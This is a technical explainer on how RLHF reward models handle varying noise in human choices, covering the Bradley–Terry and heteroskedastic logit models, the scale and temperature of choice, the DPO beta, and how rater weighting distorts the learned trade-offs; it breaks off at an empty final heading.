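# Varying human choice noise in reward models: heteroskedastic logit and the confounding of noise with preference

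## How a reward model turns choices into values, and what the temperature does

A reward model is a statistical model that gives each response to a prompt a numerical score, intended to measure how much people value that response. Developers of language models fit it to human comparisons, in which a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. After being fitted to many such choices, the reward model can score responses that no rater has seen. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

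The same rater may choose differently on different days, and two raters who want the same thing may disagree because one of them read too fast. A reward model therefore includes a random element, or noise, and the usual model assumes the same amount of it in every choice. Econometricians who study choices among separate options, such as the bus or the car, have for decades used models in which the amount varies. One is the heteroskedastic logit, in which noise depends on measured features of the person, item or situation. Applying this to reward models is hard because a careless choice between very different responses can produce the same data as a careful choice between similar ones.

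### From comparisons to a choice probability

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, and adds that political positions change and recent sources are worth checking. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The record contains only the prompt, the two responses and the winner, so it doesn't show how much better the winner was, or whether the rater cared about the name or the caveat.

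To get from such records to numbers, the modeller needs a theory of how raters choose. The usual one is the random utility model. Each response has a systematic value $r$, which the reward model tries to learn, and a random term $\varepsilon$, which changes from choice to choice. The rater picks the response with the higher sum. Write $D = r_1 - r_2$ for the reward gap, the difference in value between the two responses. The rater then picks the first response whenever

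$$r_1 + \varepsilon_1 > r_2 + \varepsilon_2, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \varepsilon_2 < \varepsilon_1 + D.$$

How often this happens depends on the distribution of the random terms. The standard assumption is that both are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a single-peaked curve with a longer tail on the right. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) traces this assumption back to the discrete choice literature. The cumulative distribution function is $\exp(-e^{-sx})$, where the positive number $s$ is the scale. The standard deviation of the random terms is about $1.28/s$, so a larger scale makes the curve narrower and the random terms smaller.

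The choice probability follows in two steps. Hold $\varepsilon_1$ at some value $x$. The rater picks the first response if $\varepsilon_2$ falls below $x + D$, which has probability $\exp(-e^{-s(x+D)})$. Now average over all values of $x$, weighting each by the Gumbel density:

$$P(\text{first}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} s e^{-sx} \exp\!\left(-e^{-sx}\right)\exp\!\left(-e^{-s(x+D)}\right)dx.$$

The last two factors combine into $\exp\!\left(-(1+e^{-sD})\,e^{-sx}\right)$, and the substitution $t = e^{-sx}$ leaves an elementary integral:

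$$P(\text{first}) = \int_0^\infty e^{-(1+e^{-sD})\,t}\,dt = \frac{1}{1+e^{-sD}} = \sigma(sD).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the gap is zero.

Gumbel noise is used because it gives the integral for the choice probability a closed form, not because human judgement requires it. Normally distributed noise gives the cumulative normal curve instead. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) compares the two and finds that they differ mainly on badly misranked pairs, where the penalty grows with the square of the reward gap under normal noise but only in proportion to the gap under Gumbel noise. Both versions have a scale, so the questions about scale apply to both.

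### The Bradley–Terry loss

Fixing $s$ at 1 gives the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes as the basis of the canonical reward model. In practice developers take a language model and add a small linear layer that converts its final internal state into a single score. They then adjust the whole network to make the observed choices as probable as possible. If $r_w$ is the score of the response the rater chose and $r_l$ the score of the one the rater rejected, each comparison contributes the loss

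$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

The loss is 0.31 on a pair that the model ranks correctly with a gap of 1, and 1.31 on a pair that it ranks wrongly by the same margin. Suppose 100 raters compare the same two responses and 73 pick the first. Widening the gap in favor of the first response lowers the loss on those 73 choices and raises it on the other 27. The total loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed share, which happens at a gap of $\log(73/27)$, or almost exactly 1. If 88 raters pick the first response, the best gap is about 2, and if 50 do, it is zero.

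The gap between two learned values therefore depends on how consistently people choose one response over the other. Raters don't report how much better a response is, so the model estimates this from their agreement, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on the assumption about noise. When choices are unanimous, the best-fitting gap is infinite, so a finite estimate depends on regularisation, early stopping or what the network has learned from similar pairs.

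### Where the model came from

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a probabilistic model of comparative judgement in 1927, and R. Duncan Luce gave a general theory of probabilistic choice in 1959. Daniel McFadden, who recalled in Access Magazine that he had drawn on both, turned the approach into an econometric method in 1974 and applied it to urban travel. According to the Nobel Prize background paper on the 2000 economics award, the psychologists treated a person's choice as intrinsically random, whereas McFadden assumed that each person chooses deterministically and used the random term to represent what the analyst has not observed. The formula is the same under both interpretations, so "noise" in a reward model can mean either that a rater wavers or that a steady rater responds to something the model does not represent.

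*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the method to deep reinforcement learning. Contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a program playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot. The average comparison took them three to five seconds. A neural network learned rewards from their choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, and the program trained on those rewards.

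### What the scale and the temperature do

The scale $s$ multiplies the reward gap $D$ inside the logistic function. Many authors prefer its reciprocal, the temperature $T = 1/s$, which makes the choice probability $\sigma(D/T)$. A high scale, or low temperature, means consistent choices. The table gives the probability that a rater picks the better response.

| Scale | Temperature | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 |
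|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 56% | 62% | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 73% | 88% | 98% |

When the gap in value is 1 (the middle column of probabilities), the rater's choices are little better than chance at scale 0.5 and fairly reliable at scale 2. As the scale falls towards zero, every probability approaches 50%, and as it rises without limit, the probability of picking the better response approaches 100%, however small the gap.

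Doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving every gap. It changes the odds to their square root, so odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives this case in percentages, with simulated raters' accuracy on a pair dropping from 90% to 75%. The paper also tests how much this noise affects a method that uses comparisons to correct a faulty reward function. In a small simulated grid world, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 did no harm, but doubling it reduced performance.

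Temperature describes only one kind of error. At any positive temperature, the better response is still the more likely choice, so the formula cannot fit a rater whose bias leads them to pick the worse response most of the time. It also doesn't fit occasional lapses of attention, which affect easy comparisons as well as hard ones. Christiano and colleagues handled lapses separately by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. The probability of choosing the better response then levels off at 95%, whereas the plain logistic curve approaches 100%.

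### Why a single common scale drops out

In the table, 73% appears three times, at scale 0.5 with a gap of 2, at scale 1 with a gap of 1, and at scale 2 with a gap of 0.5. Someone who sees only choices cannot tell these cases apart, because the probability depends only on the product $sD$. More data would give a more precise estimate of the product but still leave its two factors unknown. In econometric terms, choices identify only the product.

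If all choices share one scale, this costs nothing. Define new rewards $r' = s\,r$. A model with rewards $r'$ and a scale of 1 gives the same probability for every possible pair as the original, so the modeller can set the scale to 1 and let the rewards absorb it. The order of the responses stays the same, and so do the ratios between gaps: if A beats B by twice as much as C beats D, that remains true after the rescaling. Only the unit changes. Rewards now come in units of noise, and a gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. (The zero point is arbitrary too, since adding a constant to both responses leaves their difference alone.)

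Setting the scale to 1 is one of several conventions. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which treats a person's reward as a weighted mix of several components, requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. Suppose the choices imply coefficients of 1.2 on helpfulness and 0.8 on brevity. They sum to 2, so the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 and the temperature is 0.5. The temperature has a definite value here only because the weights must sum to one.

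Bierlaire warns in *Derivation of the logit model* that a scale the data do not identify still exists, and that it matters when someone applies the model in a particular context. A reward model fitted to careful raters could rank every pair correctly for hurried raters and still predict far too much agreement among them.

### Two parameters called beta

Much of the reward-learning literature calls the scale of human choice the rationality parameter and writes it $\beta$. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) follows this usage and writes the choice probability as $\sigma(\beta D)$. The same letter also denotes a quantity in language model training that is unrelated to how people choose.

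After fitting a reward model, developers train the language model to earn high rewards while staying close to its starting point. They subtract a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's distribution of responses has moved from the original one. The weight on the penalty is the KL coefficient, here $\lambda$. In the best solution, the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

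$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. Only the ratio of reward to $\lambda$ matters. Doubling every reward therefore changes the trained model unless the developer doubles $\lambda$ as well, so the free choice of unit for rewards stays harmless only if the KL coefficient moves with it.

In direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, the KL coefficient appears inside the logistic function, where the scale of human choice would be. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the coefficient as $\beta$, solve the equation above for the reward, and substitute the result into the Bradley–Terry formula. Terms that depend only on the prompt cancel, and the probability that a rater prefers the first response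 becomes $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the first response than that of the second. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) accordingly describes DPO's $\beta$ as the inverse temperature of a classifier.

Rafailov and colleagues could use a single symbol because the Bradley–Terry model fixes the human scale at 1. Kruzhilov keeps the noise in the derivation and finds that DPO's $\beta$ is the KL coefficient divided by the temperature of the raters, or in the present notation

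$$\beta_{\text{DPO}} = \lambda s.$$

A $\beta$ of 0.1 may mean a KL coefficient of 0.1 with raters at scale 1, or a coefficient of 0.2 with raters at scale 0.5. Both readings give the same loss for every pair and every language model, so trying several values of $\beta$ cannot show which is right. Interpreting the two factors separately requires outside information or a fixed unit for the reward.

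Kruzhilov also found that lowering $\beta$, which is usually expected to let the model move further from its starting point, can instead keep it close to that point. The experiment trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the HelpSteer3 preference dataset using plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate. Reducing $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.002 raised the final divergence from 0.54 to 0.83 per token, but at values below 0.002 the model hardly moved, because $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient and a very small value shrinks every training step. Retuning the learning rate partly compensates, and the adaptive optimisers in common use often hide the effect. A value of $\beta$ that works well in DPO is therefore poor evidence of how noisy the raters were.

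Papers use different symbols for the KL coefficient, and one of them is also used for the temperature of choice. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, writes the coefficient as $\lambda_{KL}$ to keep $\beta$ free for other parameters. Liu and colleagues write it as $\tau$, which *The Missing Coefficients* uses for the temperature of choice.

### When the scale is not common

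The argument for setting the scale to 1 assumes that every choice has the same scale. Bierlaire's lecture slides list among the assumptions of the logit model that the random terms have one scale parameter across all options and all people. This is a strong assumption for ratings of language-model responses. Some raters are experts and others are guessing, two short factual answers are easier to compare than two long essays, and a person judges differently at the end of a shift.

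Several approaches drop the assumption of a single, fixed rationality parameter. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) gives each person a separate parameter. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes models whose parameter depends on both the rater and the question, and Horter and colleagues let it vary from one comparison to the next.

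Suppose two raters value a pair of responses identically, with a true gap of 1. The careful rater has a scale of 2 and picks the better response 88% of the time, while the hurried rater has a scale of 0.5 and picks it 62% of the time. With the scale fixed at 1, the modeller would have to double the rewards to describe the careful rater and halve them to describe the hurried one. No single set of rewards does both, so a modeller who fixes the scale at 1 for everyone has to attribute the difference in the raters' choices to something other than care.

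## What goes wrong when noise varies and the model assumes it does not

Assuming a fixed scale does more harm when noise depends on what is being compared. If careful and hurried raters want the same things and see the same mix of pairs, the model loses precision but still ranks the responses mostly correctly. But if raters find some qualities harder to judge than others, the model can reverse the trade-off between those qualities, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind will not correct the error.

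### When noise has nothing to do with the responses

Take again a careful rater with a scale of 2 and a hurried one with a scale of 0.5, who value every response identically. Each makes half the choices, chance decides who sees which pair, and the dataset does not record who chose. The probability of picking the better response at a reward gap of $D$ is then the average of two logistic curves:

$$P(D) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(2D) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(0.5D).$$

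Both curves equal one half at a gap of zero and rise with the gap, so their average does too. People still choose the better response more than half the time, and they agree more often as the gap widens. The same holds for any mixture of positive scales.

The curve does change shape, and no single logistic curve matches it at both small and large gaps. For small gaps, it is as steep as a logistic curve with the average scale, 1.25. For large gaps, the careful rater hardly ever errs, so the hurried rater makes nearly all the remaining mistakes, and the curve approaches 100% as slowly as the hurried rater's accuracy does. The last column of the table gives the gap that a Bradley–Terry model with a scale of 1 would infer from each pair on its own.

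| True gap | Careful rater | Hurried rater | Pooled | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 56% | 65% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 88% | 62% | 75% | 1.11 |
| 2 | 98% | 73% | 86% | 1.79 |
| 4 | over 99% | 88% | 94% | 2.76 |

The reward model infers the gaps in the right order, but it makes the large ones too small relative to the others. A true gap of 4 is four times as large as a gap of 1, but the model infers it to be only two and a half times as large. This affects training because the size of the gap determines how far the language model shifts towards the better response.

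The inferred gaps also fail to add up. If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, the pooled choices imply a gap of 1.11 for each of those pairs but only 1.79 between A and C. A reward model gives each response one score, so its gaps must add up and it cannot match all three. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best fit spaces the responses 0.99 apart. It predicts 73% agreement on the close pairs and 88% on the distant one, but the true figures are 75% and 86%.

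The order stays correct in that example because raters compare every pair of responses equally often, and the fitted scores then rank responses by their number of wins. If raters compare some pairs more often than others, the order can be wrong. Suppose A is worth 2 and raters compare it only with C, which is worth 0. B is worth 1.9, and raters compare it only with D, which is worth 0.95 and which they also compare with C. The model scores A 1.79 above C from their direct comparison. It scores B 2.13 above C by adding the two smaller gaps, so it wrongly ranks B above A.

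*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) studies a general version of this problem, in which the choice probability is an unknown increasing function of the reward gap. Kallus warns that assuming the wrong function can bias the inferred rewards and misalign the model trained on them. The average of the two logistic curves is one such increasing function, and it is the same for every pair only because the noise does not depend on the prompt or the responses.

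Pooling also wastes data. Near a gap of zero, a small increase in the gap raises the choice probability by $s/4$ times that increase, and the information in a comparison grows with the square of this slope. One choice by the careful rater is therefore worth 16 by the hurried one. A modeller who knew each rater's scale could weight their choices accordingly. A modeller who pools them keeps a fraction

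$$\frac{(\text{mean of } s)^2}{\text{mean of } s^2} = \frac{1.25^2}{2.125} \approx 0.74$$

of the information about small gaps, and so needs about 36% more comparisons for the same precision.

### When some qualities are harder to judge

There are good reasons to think that noise depends on content. Horter and colleagues expect choices to be less reliable when cognitive biases are likely to distort judgement, and some kinds of response trigger those biases more than others. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, notes that preference datasets mix questions from different domains, some of them intrinsically harder to evaluate. Sun compares using one Bradley–Terry model for all of them to using one rating system for chess, Go and poker. Luck matters more in poker, so the better player wins less often, and a common rating would understate the differences in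 skill between poker players.

A small example shows how this distorts values. Suppose responses differ only in tone and correctness, and every rater values a better tone at 1 and a correct answer at 2. Raters judge tone at a scale of 2 because it is obvious at a glance, and correctness at a scale of 0.5 because checking facts is hard.

| Quality | True worth | Scale | Worth × scale | Better response chosen | Inferred worth |
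|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 2 |
| Correctness | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 1 |

In pairs that differ only in tone, raters choose the better tone 88% of the time. In pairs that differ only in correctness, they choose the correct answer 73% of the time. A model with the scale fixed at 1 converts these shares into gaps of 2 and 1, and so reverses the trade-off. Given a correct but rude answer and a polite but wrong one, the raters' values favor the correct answer by 1, whereas the fitted rewards favor the polite one by 1. A language model trained on those rewards would learn to sacrifice accuracy for charm. (The same percentages would also arise if raters really did value tone twice as much and judged both qualities equally well.)

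The error depends on which pairs are in the dataset. Suppose the dataset also includes an equal number of pairs that set a correct, rude answer against a wrong, polite one, and raters judge these at a scale of 0.5 too. They pick the correct answer 62% of the time. The best-fitting worths are now about 1.35 for tone and 1.50 for correctness, so the order is right but the ratio of correctness to tone is 1.1 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. Two teams could therefore sample the same raters with different mixtures of pairs and publish different values for them.

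### Why more data does not help

Yatchew and Griliches (1985), in *Specification Error in Probit Models*, showed that probit estimates are inconsistent (they do not converge to the true values as the data grow) when the noise varies but the model assumes it is constant. The probit is the choice model with normally distributed noise, and the result also holds for the logit.

Varying noise is a more serious problem in a choice model than in linear regression. If an analyst predicts house prices in dollars and the errors are larger for big houses, the estimated effect of an extra room is still right on average, and only the usual measure of its uncertainty is wrong. Prices have their own unit, but in a choice model the analyst sees only which option won, and so has to measure values in units of noise. If correctness comes with four times as much noise as tone, the two are measured in different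 units, and no amount of data on the same kinds of pair changes that.

Robust standard errors don't fix the problem either. The blog of Stata, a statistics package, describes a simulation in which a probit model that ignores uneven noise estimates the average effect of a variable on the choice probability. The estimates were far from the true effect, and a test rejected the true value every time, with or without robust standard errors. Robust standard errors correctly describe the uncertainty around the value the estimates converge to, but that value isn't the true effect.

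Yatchew and Griliches also derived what happens when the model omits something that affects choices. Even if the missing variable is unrelated to those in the model, its influence becomes part of the noise and shrinks the other coefficients towards zero. Suppose raters enjoy humor and the reward model cannot represent it. If differences in humor are normally distributed and add as much variance as the existing noise, a probit's coefficients shrink to about 71% of their previous size. If the shrinkage is the same for every comparison, the trade-offs between the remaining variables don't change. But humor probably varies more between two short stories than between two solutions to an equation. Even if no rater was careless, the model would then understate what raters value in stories relative to what they value in mathematics.

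### Which raters count most

So far the raters have agreed about values. When they disagree, a fixed-scale model has to average their values, and each rater's weight in the average depends on how consistently they choose. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, derive these weights for a reward model that is linear in features of the response.

Give each rater a list of weights $v$ on those features, and let $X$ be the difference in features between the two responses. The rater picks the first response with probability $\sigma(X \cdot v)$. The size of $v$ combines how much the rater cares with how consistently the rater chooses, since choices depend only on the product. A standard reward model fits one list $w$ to everybody. Setting the derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss to zero gives

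$$\mathbb{E}_X[\sigma(X \cdot w)\,X] = \mathbb{E}_{X,v}[\sigma(X \cdot v)\,X].$$

The next step needs an assumption about the data: across pairs, the feature differences $X$ follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A result called Stein's lemma then applies. For any smooth function $g$, it gives $\mathbb{E}[X g(X)] = \Sigma\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(X)]$. The gradient of $\sigma(X \cdot v)$ is $\sigma'(X \cdot v)\,v$, so the equation becomes

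$$\Sigma\,\mathbb{E}_X[\sigma'(X \cdot w)]\,w = \Sigma\,\mathbb{E}_v\big[\mathbb{E}_X[\sigma'(X \cdot v)]\,v\big].$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ cancels if it is invertible, and the factor in front of $w$ on the left is just a positive number. What remains is a weighted average of the raters:

$$w \propto \mathbb{E}_v[\omega(v)\,v], \qquad \omega(v) = \mathbb{E}_X[\sigma'(X \cdot v)].$$

The derivative $\sigma'$ equals $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is the variance of a single choice. It is 0.25 for an evenly split rater, 0.10 for one who picks a response 88% of the time and 0.02 for one who picks it 98% of the time. Standard reward learning therefore gives less weight to more decisive raters.

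If raters share the same values and differ only in scale, their lists of coefficients are proportional to one another, and any weighted average of the lists gives the same trade-offs. So when noise varies only between raters and feature differences are normally distributed, the pooled model still recovers the right trade-offs, even though the pooled curve has the wrong shape. When raters' values differ, the trade-offs it recovers also depend on how much weight each rater gets.

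Suppose half the raters put a weight of 2 on detail and −1 on humor, and the other half put 0 on detail and 1 on humor. The average weights are 1 on detail and 0 on humor. Aouad and colleagues use this example to show that standard reward learning does not recover the average. If the features are independent and have equal variance, the first group is more decisive, so the fit weights its preferences by 0.14 and the second group's by 0.21. The fitted model then values humor 0.23 times as much as detail.

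Under the normal assumption, a rater's weighted contribution levels off at a constant as $v$ grows, because the weight falls in inverse proportion to the size of $v$. A rater who cares a hundred times as much as another extremely decisive rater therefore has about the same influence. Aouad and colleagues state that the most decisive raters drop out entirely because their weighted contribution tends to zero, which is wrong under this assumption.

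Whether decisive raters count for too little depends on why they are decisive. Suppose two raters' lists differ fourfold in size, so that $X \cdot v$ has a standard deviation of 0.5 for the first and 2 for the second. The second rater then has about 2.6 times as much influence on the fitted model. If the second cares four times as much, that influence is too small for anyone who wants the average of people's values, the target Aouad and colleagues adopt. If both care equally and the second is just more careful, the second has too much influence.

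Real feature differences may not be normally distributed, in which case the formula for the weights is no longer exact, but the underlying problem remains. In another example from the same paper, 70% of people prefer one option by 1 and 30% prefer the alternative by a larger amount, say 4. The average preference favors the alternative by 0.5, yet the first option wins about 52% of choices, so the reward model gives it the higher score. Raising the minority's preference from 4 to 100 hardly changes the result, because those raters already choose the alternative 98% of the time.

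Aouad and colleagues also measured the error in a more realistic simulation. They used GPT-4o-mini to imitate 200 people, each described by answers to about 500 survey questions, and recorded each persona's probability of preferring one response to another across 43,834 pairs. Standard reward learning differed from the average persona on about 12% of pairs. Multiplying the variance between personas by 12 raised this to 18%. The weighting accounts for only part of the disagreement, because a model with 2,880 features also makes ordinary estimation errors. Their sign estimator, which is meant to recover the direction of the average without this weighting, did better in both settings.

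### What simulations with a wrong scale found

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when the assumed rationality parameter is wrong. The researchers simulated people instructing a robot on a 10-by-10 grid of colored tiles. Each of four colors carried a reward, which the robot had to infer from five pieces of feedback: demonstrations of a good path, comparisons of two paths, or decisions about when to stop the robot. The robot assumed either the person's true rationality parameter, a default of 1, or an estimate from 20 earlier answers about rewards it already knew. They measured regret on a scale where 0 means the robot acts as well as if it knew the true rewards and 1 means it does no better than acting at random.

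When people were noisier than the default implied, using the default led to much higher regret than using the estimated parameter, which did almost as well as the true one. The default did little harm when people were more consistent than it implied. A shared error in the scale would normally only change the unit of the rewards, but here the researchers had fixed that unit by considering only sets of four color values with a combined length of one.

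Overestimating rationality did more harm because it leads the model to treat every mistake as strong evidence. Ghosal and colleagues prove that if a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true rewards falls exponentially as the assumed rationality parameter rises. Suppose two options differ in true reward by 1, and the rival hypothesis is that they are equally good. At an assumed parameter of 5, it takes about six correct choices to offset the evidence from one mistake against the true rewards. At 0.5, it takes about 1.3. With only five pieces of feedback, a robot that assumes too much rationality may never recover from one mistake, and it will also be too confident in its conclusion.

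Underestimating rationality also raised the error in the estimated reward values, even where regret hardly changed. A robot can choose a good path using inaccurate reward estimates if that path still scores highest. The advice to err on the low side when estimating rationality is therefore more useful for getting good behavior than for measuring how much people value each thing.

The researchers repeated the test with simulated people whose errors were systematic. Estimating the parameter helped when these people were short-sighted or fixated on the most intense moments, but not when they were too optimistic about outcomes. When short-sightedness and fixation were combined, regret was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with the estimated parameter and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases. In another test with short-sighted demonstrators, lowering the assumed parameter from 1 to 0.5 improved the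 default's results relative to the other methods, and raising it to 5 made them worse.

A user study with seven people, who each gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons, had similar results. For the demonstrations they had to steer in real time, at six steps per second, but they could take as long as they liked over the comparisons. Estimating the parameter improved inference from the demonstrations (p = 0.02) and made no clear difference for the comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The improvement was clearest when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). The participants worked from rewards shown on the screen, so the study tests how noisily people express values they are given rather than what they value themselves.

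Newer experiments give less direct evidence. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* doubled the temperature of the simulated raters but kept it at 1 in the learning formula, and performance fell. The change made the labels less informative and also made the assumed temperature wrong, so either could explain the drop. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) simulated people with a rationality parameter of 20, while the learner assumed 1. That is a large underestimate, but the parameter was the same for every type of question, so the learned rewards could in principle compensate for it.

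An incorrect parameter can also affect which questions the learner asks. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses rationality parameters to decide which conversations to show to which raters. Its method remained stable when the parameters used for that decision, and only that decision, contained random errors of up to 1, 2 or 3. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, however, correcting the parameter used to choose questions brought a large improvement. The simulated people had a parameter of 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons, but the default was 1 for both, so a robot using the default could not take into account that comparisons were more reliable.

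## Heteroskedastic logit: making noise depend on the rater, item and situation

A heteroskedastic (unequal-variance) logit estimates how noisy each choice is along with the rewards. It keeps the logistic formula but replaces the fixed scale with a function of measurable variables, such as the rater's training, the length of the responses, or how many comparisons the rater has already made that day.

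### The model and its unit

The usual form is

$$P(\text{first}) = \sigma(sD), \qquad s = e^{g^\top z},$$

where $z$ is a list of features of the rater, the item and the situation, and $g$ is a list of coefficients to estimate. The exponential keeps the scale positive and makes effects multiply. A coefficient of 0.69 doubles the scale for each unit of its feature, and a coefficient of −0.69 halves it.

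Suppose the coefficients are 0.5 for an expert rater, −0.1 for each hour since the shift began and −0.7 for a pair of long essays. An expert who compares two short answers at the start of a shift has a scale of $e^{0.5} = 1.65$ and picks the better response 84% of the time when the gap is 1. A non-expert who compares two long essays after four hours has a scale of $e^{-1.1} = 0.33$ and picks the better one 58% of the time for the same gap.

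Researchers who survey people about health and transport have considered many features that might affect noise. *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation* lists question complexity, the number of options and differences in respondents' behavior, and hypothesizes that noise depends on the type of question and its place in the survey. Bradley and Daly (1994), in *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue*, used a related method to test for fatigue.

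The list $z$ must not include a constant. A constant would multiply every scale by the same number, and dividing all the rewards by that number would leave the predictions unchanged. Without a constant, a choice whose features are all zero has a scale of 1, and rewards are measured in units of the noise in that baseline choice. The careful rater picks the better response 88% of the time and the hurried one picks it 62% of the time, and the model predicts the same choices whichever rater is the baseline. If the careful rater is the baseline, the fitted reward gap is 2 and the hurried rater's scale is 0.25. If the hurried rater is the baseline, the gap is 0.5 and the careful rater's scale is 4.

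The model can also repair the trade-off between tone and correctness, given the right pairs. In that example raters picked the better tone 88% of the time, the correct answer 73% of the time, and a correct, rude answer over a wrong, polite one 62% of the time. These shares correspond to log-odds of 2, 1 and 0.5. Let tone-only pairs have a scale of 1 and let all pairs that differ in correctness share an unknown scale $s$. If $t$ and $c$ are the worths of tone and correctness, then

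$$t = 2, \qquad sc = 1, \qquad s(c - t) = 0.5.$$

Subtracting the last equation from the second gives $st = 0.5$, so $s = 0.25$ and $c = 4$. Correctness is worth twice as much as tone, which is the true ratio. Without the mixed pairs, only $sc = 1$ would remain, and any value of $c$ would fit. The answer also depends on mixed pairs being exactly as noisy as pairs that differ only in correctness.

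*Preference heterogeneity in health valuation* shows how much difference a varying scale can make with real choices. In the study, 983 people in Peru each answered 34 questions comparing states of health. Letting the scale vary reduced the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of misfit that penalises extra coefficients, from 38,982 to 38,384. It also gave all 20 coefficients for health problems the right sign, whereas two had the wrong sign with a fixed scale, as if people preferred to be sicker.

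### The likelihood and its gradients

For comparison $i$, let $y_i$ be 1 if the rater picked the first response and 0 otherwise. Let $D_i$ be the gap that a reward model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the pair, and write $s_i = e^{g^\top z_i}$ and $p_i = \sigma(s_i D_i)$. The log-likelihood is

$$\ell(\theta, g) = \sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i)\,\big],$$

and its gradients are

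$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta} = \sum_i (y_i - p_i)\, s_i\, \frac{\partial D_i}{\partial \theta}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial g} = \sum_i (y_i - p_i)\, s_i D_i\, z_i.$$

The gradient for $\theta$ is the Bradley–Terry gradient with the scale both inside the predicted probability $p_i$ and as a multiplier. The gradient for $g$ raises the scale of choices with similar features when the rater picks the higher-reward response, and lowers it otherwise. The largest updates come from raters picking the lower-reward response when the reward gap is large. Pairs with a gap of zero have no effect on $g$, because people split evenly between equally good responses at any scale. Even a large dataset of near-ties therefore provides little information about noise.

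If the reward is linear in $\theta$ and the scales are fixed, the log-likelihood is concave in $\theta$, so it has no separate local peaks and any standard optimiser will find the best fit. This is no longer guaranteed when $g$ is also unknown, because when a rater chooses the better response, the log-likelihood is convex in $\log s$ whenever $sD$ is below about 1.28. It therefore helps to run the optimiser from several starting points.

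### A scale is not a loss weight

Giving a careless rater a low scale is different from giving that rater's choices less weight in the loss, because the scale changes the gap that best explains the choices and the weight does not.

Suppose 75% of raters pick response A over response B. The best-fitting gap solves $\sigma(sD) = 0.75$, so

$$D = \frac{\log 3}{s} \approx \frac{1.10}{s}.$$

At a scale of 1 the gap is 1.10, and at a scale of 0.5 it is 2.20. Halving the scale doubles the inferred gap because, if raters are that noisy, only a large difference in value could have produced 75% agreement. Now keep the scale at 1 and give the pair a loss weight of $w$. The loss is

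$$-w\,\big[\,0.75\log\sigma(D) + 0.25\log\sigma(-D)\,\big],$$

which is lowest at $D = 1.10$ for every positive $w$. Halving the weight matters only when the pair shares parameters with other pairs, which then have relatively more influence on them.

Weighting raters also can't account for differences in their noise. Suppose equal numbers of careful and hurried raters judge the same pair, and the careful raters pick the better response 88% of the time while the hurried raters pick it 62% of the time. If the careful raters get four times the weight, the fitted probability is the weighted average, 83%, which implies a reward gap of 1.58. Other weights give other gaps between 0.5 and 2, but no single gap fits both groups. With a scale for each group, a gap of 1 fits both when it is multiplied by 2 for careful raters and by 0.5 for hurried ones.

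A low scale reduces a rater's influence when more careful raters judge the same pairs. A comparison's information about the reward gap is $s^2 p(1-p)$, so the careful raters mostly determine the estimate unless the gaps are large. But on pairs that only hurried raters have seen, a low scale makes the estimated gaps larger. A developer who assigns a low scale to suspected careless raters as a precaution would therefore increase the reward differences the model learns on exactly those pairs.

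### Testing whether two datasets differ only in noise

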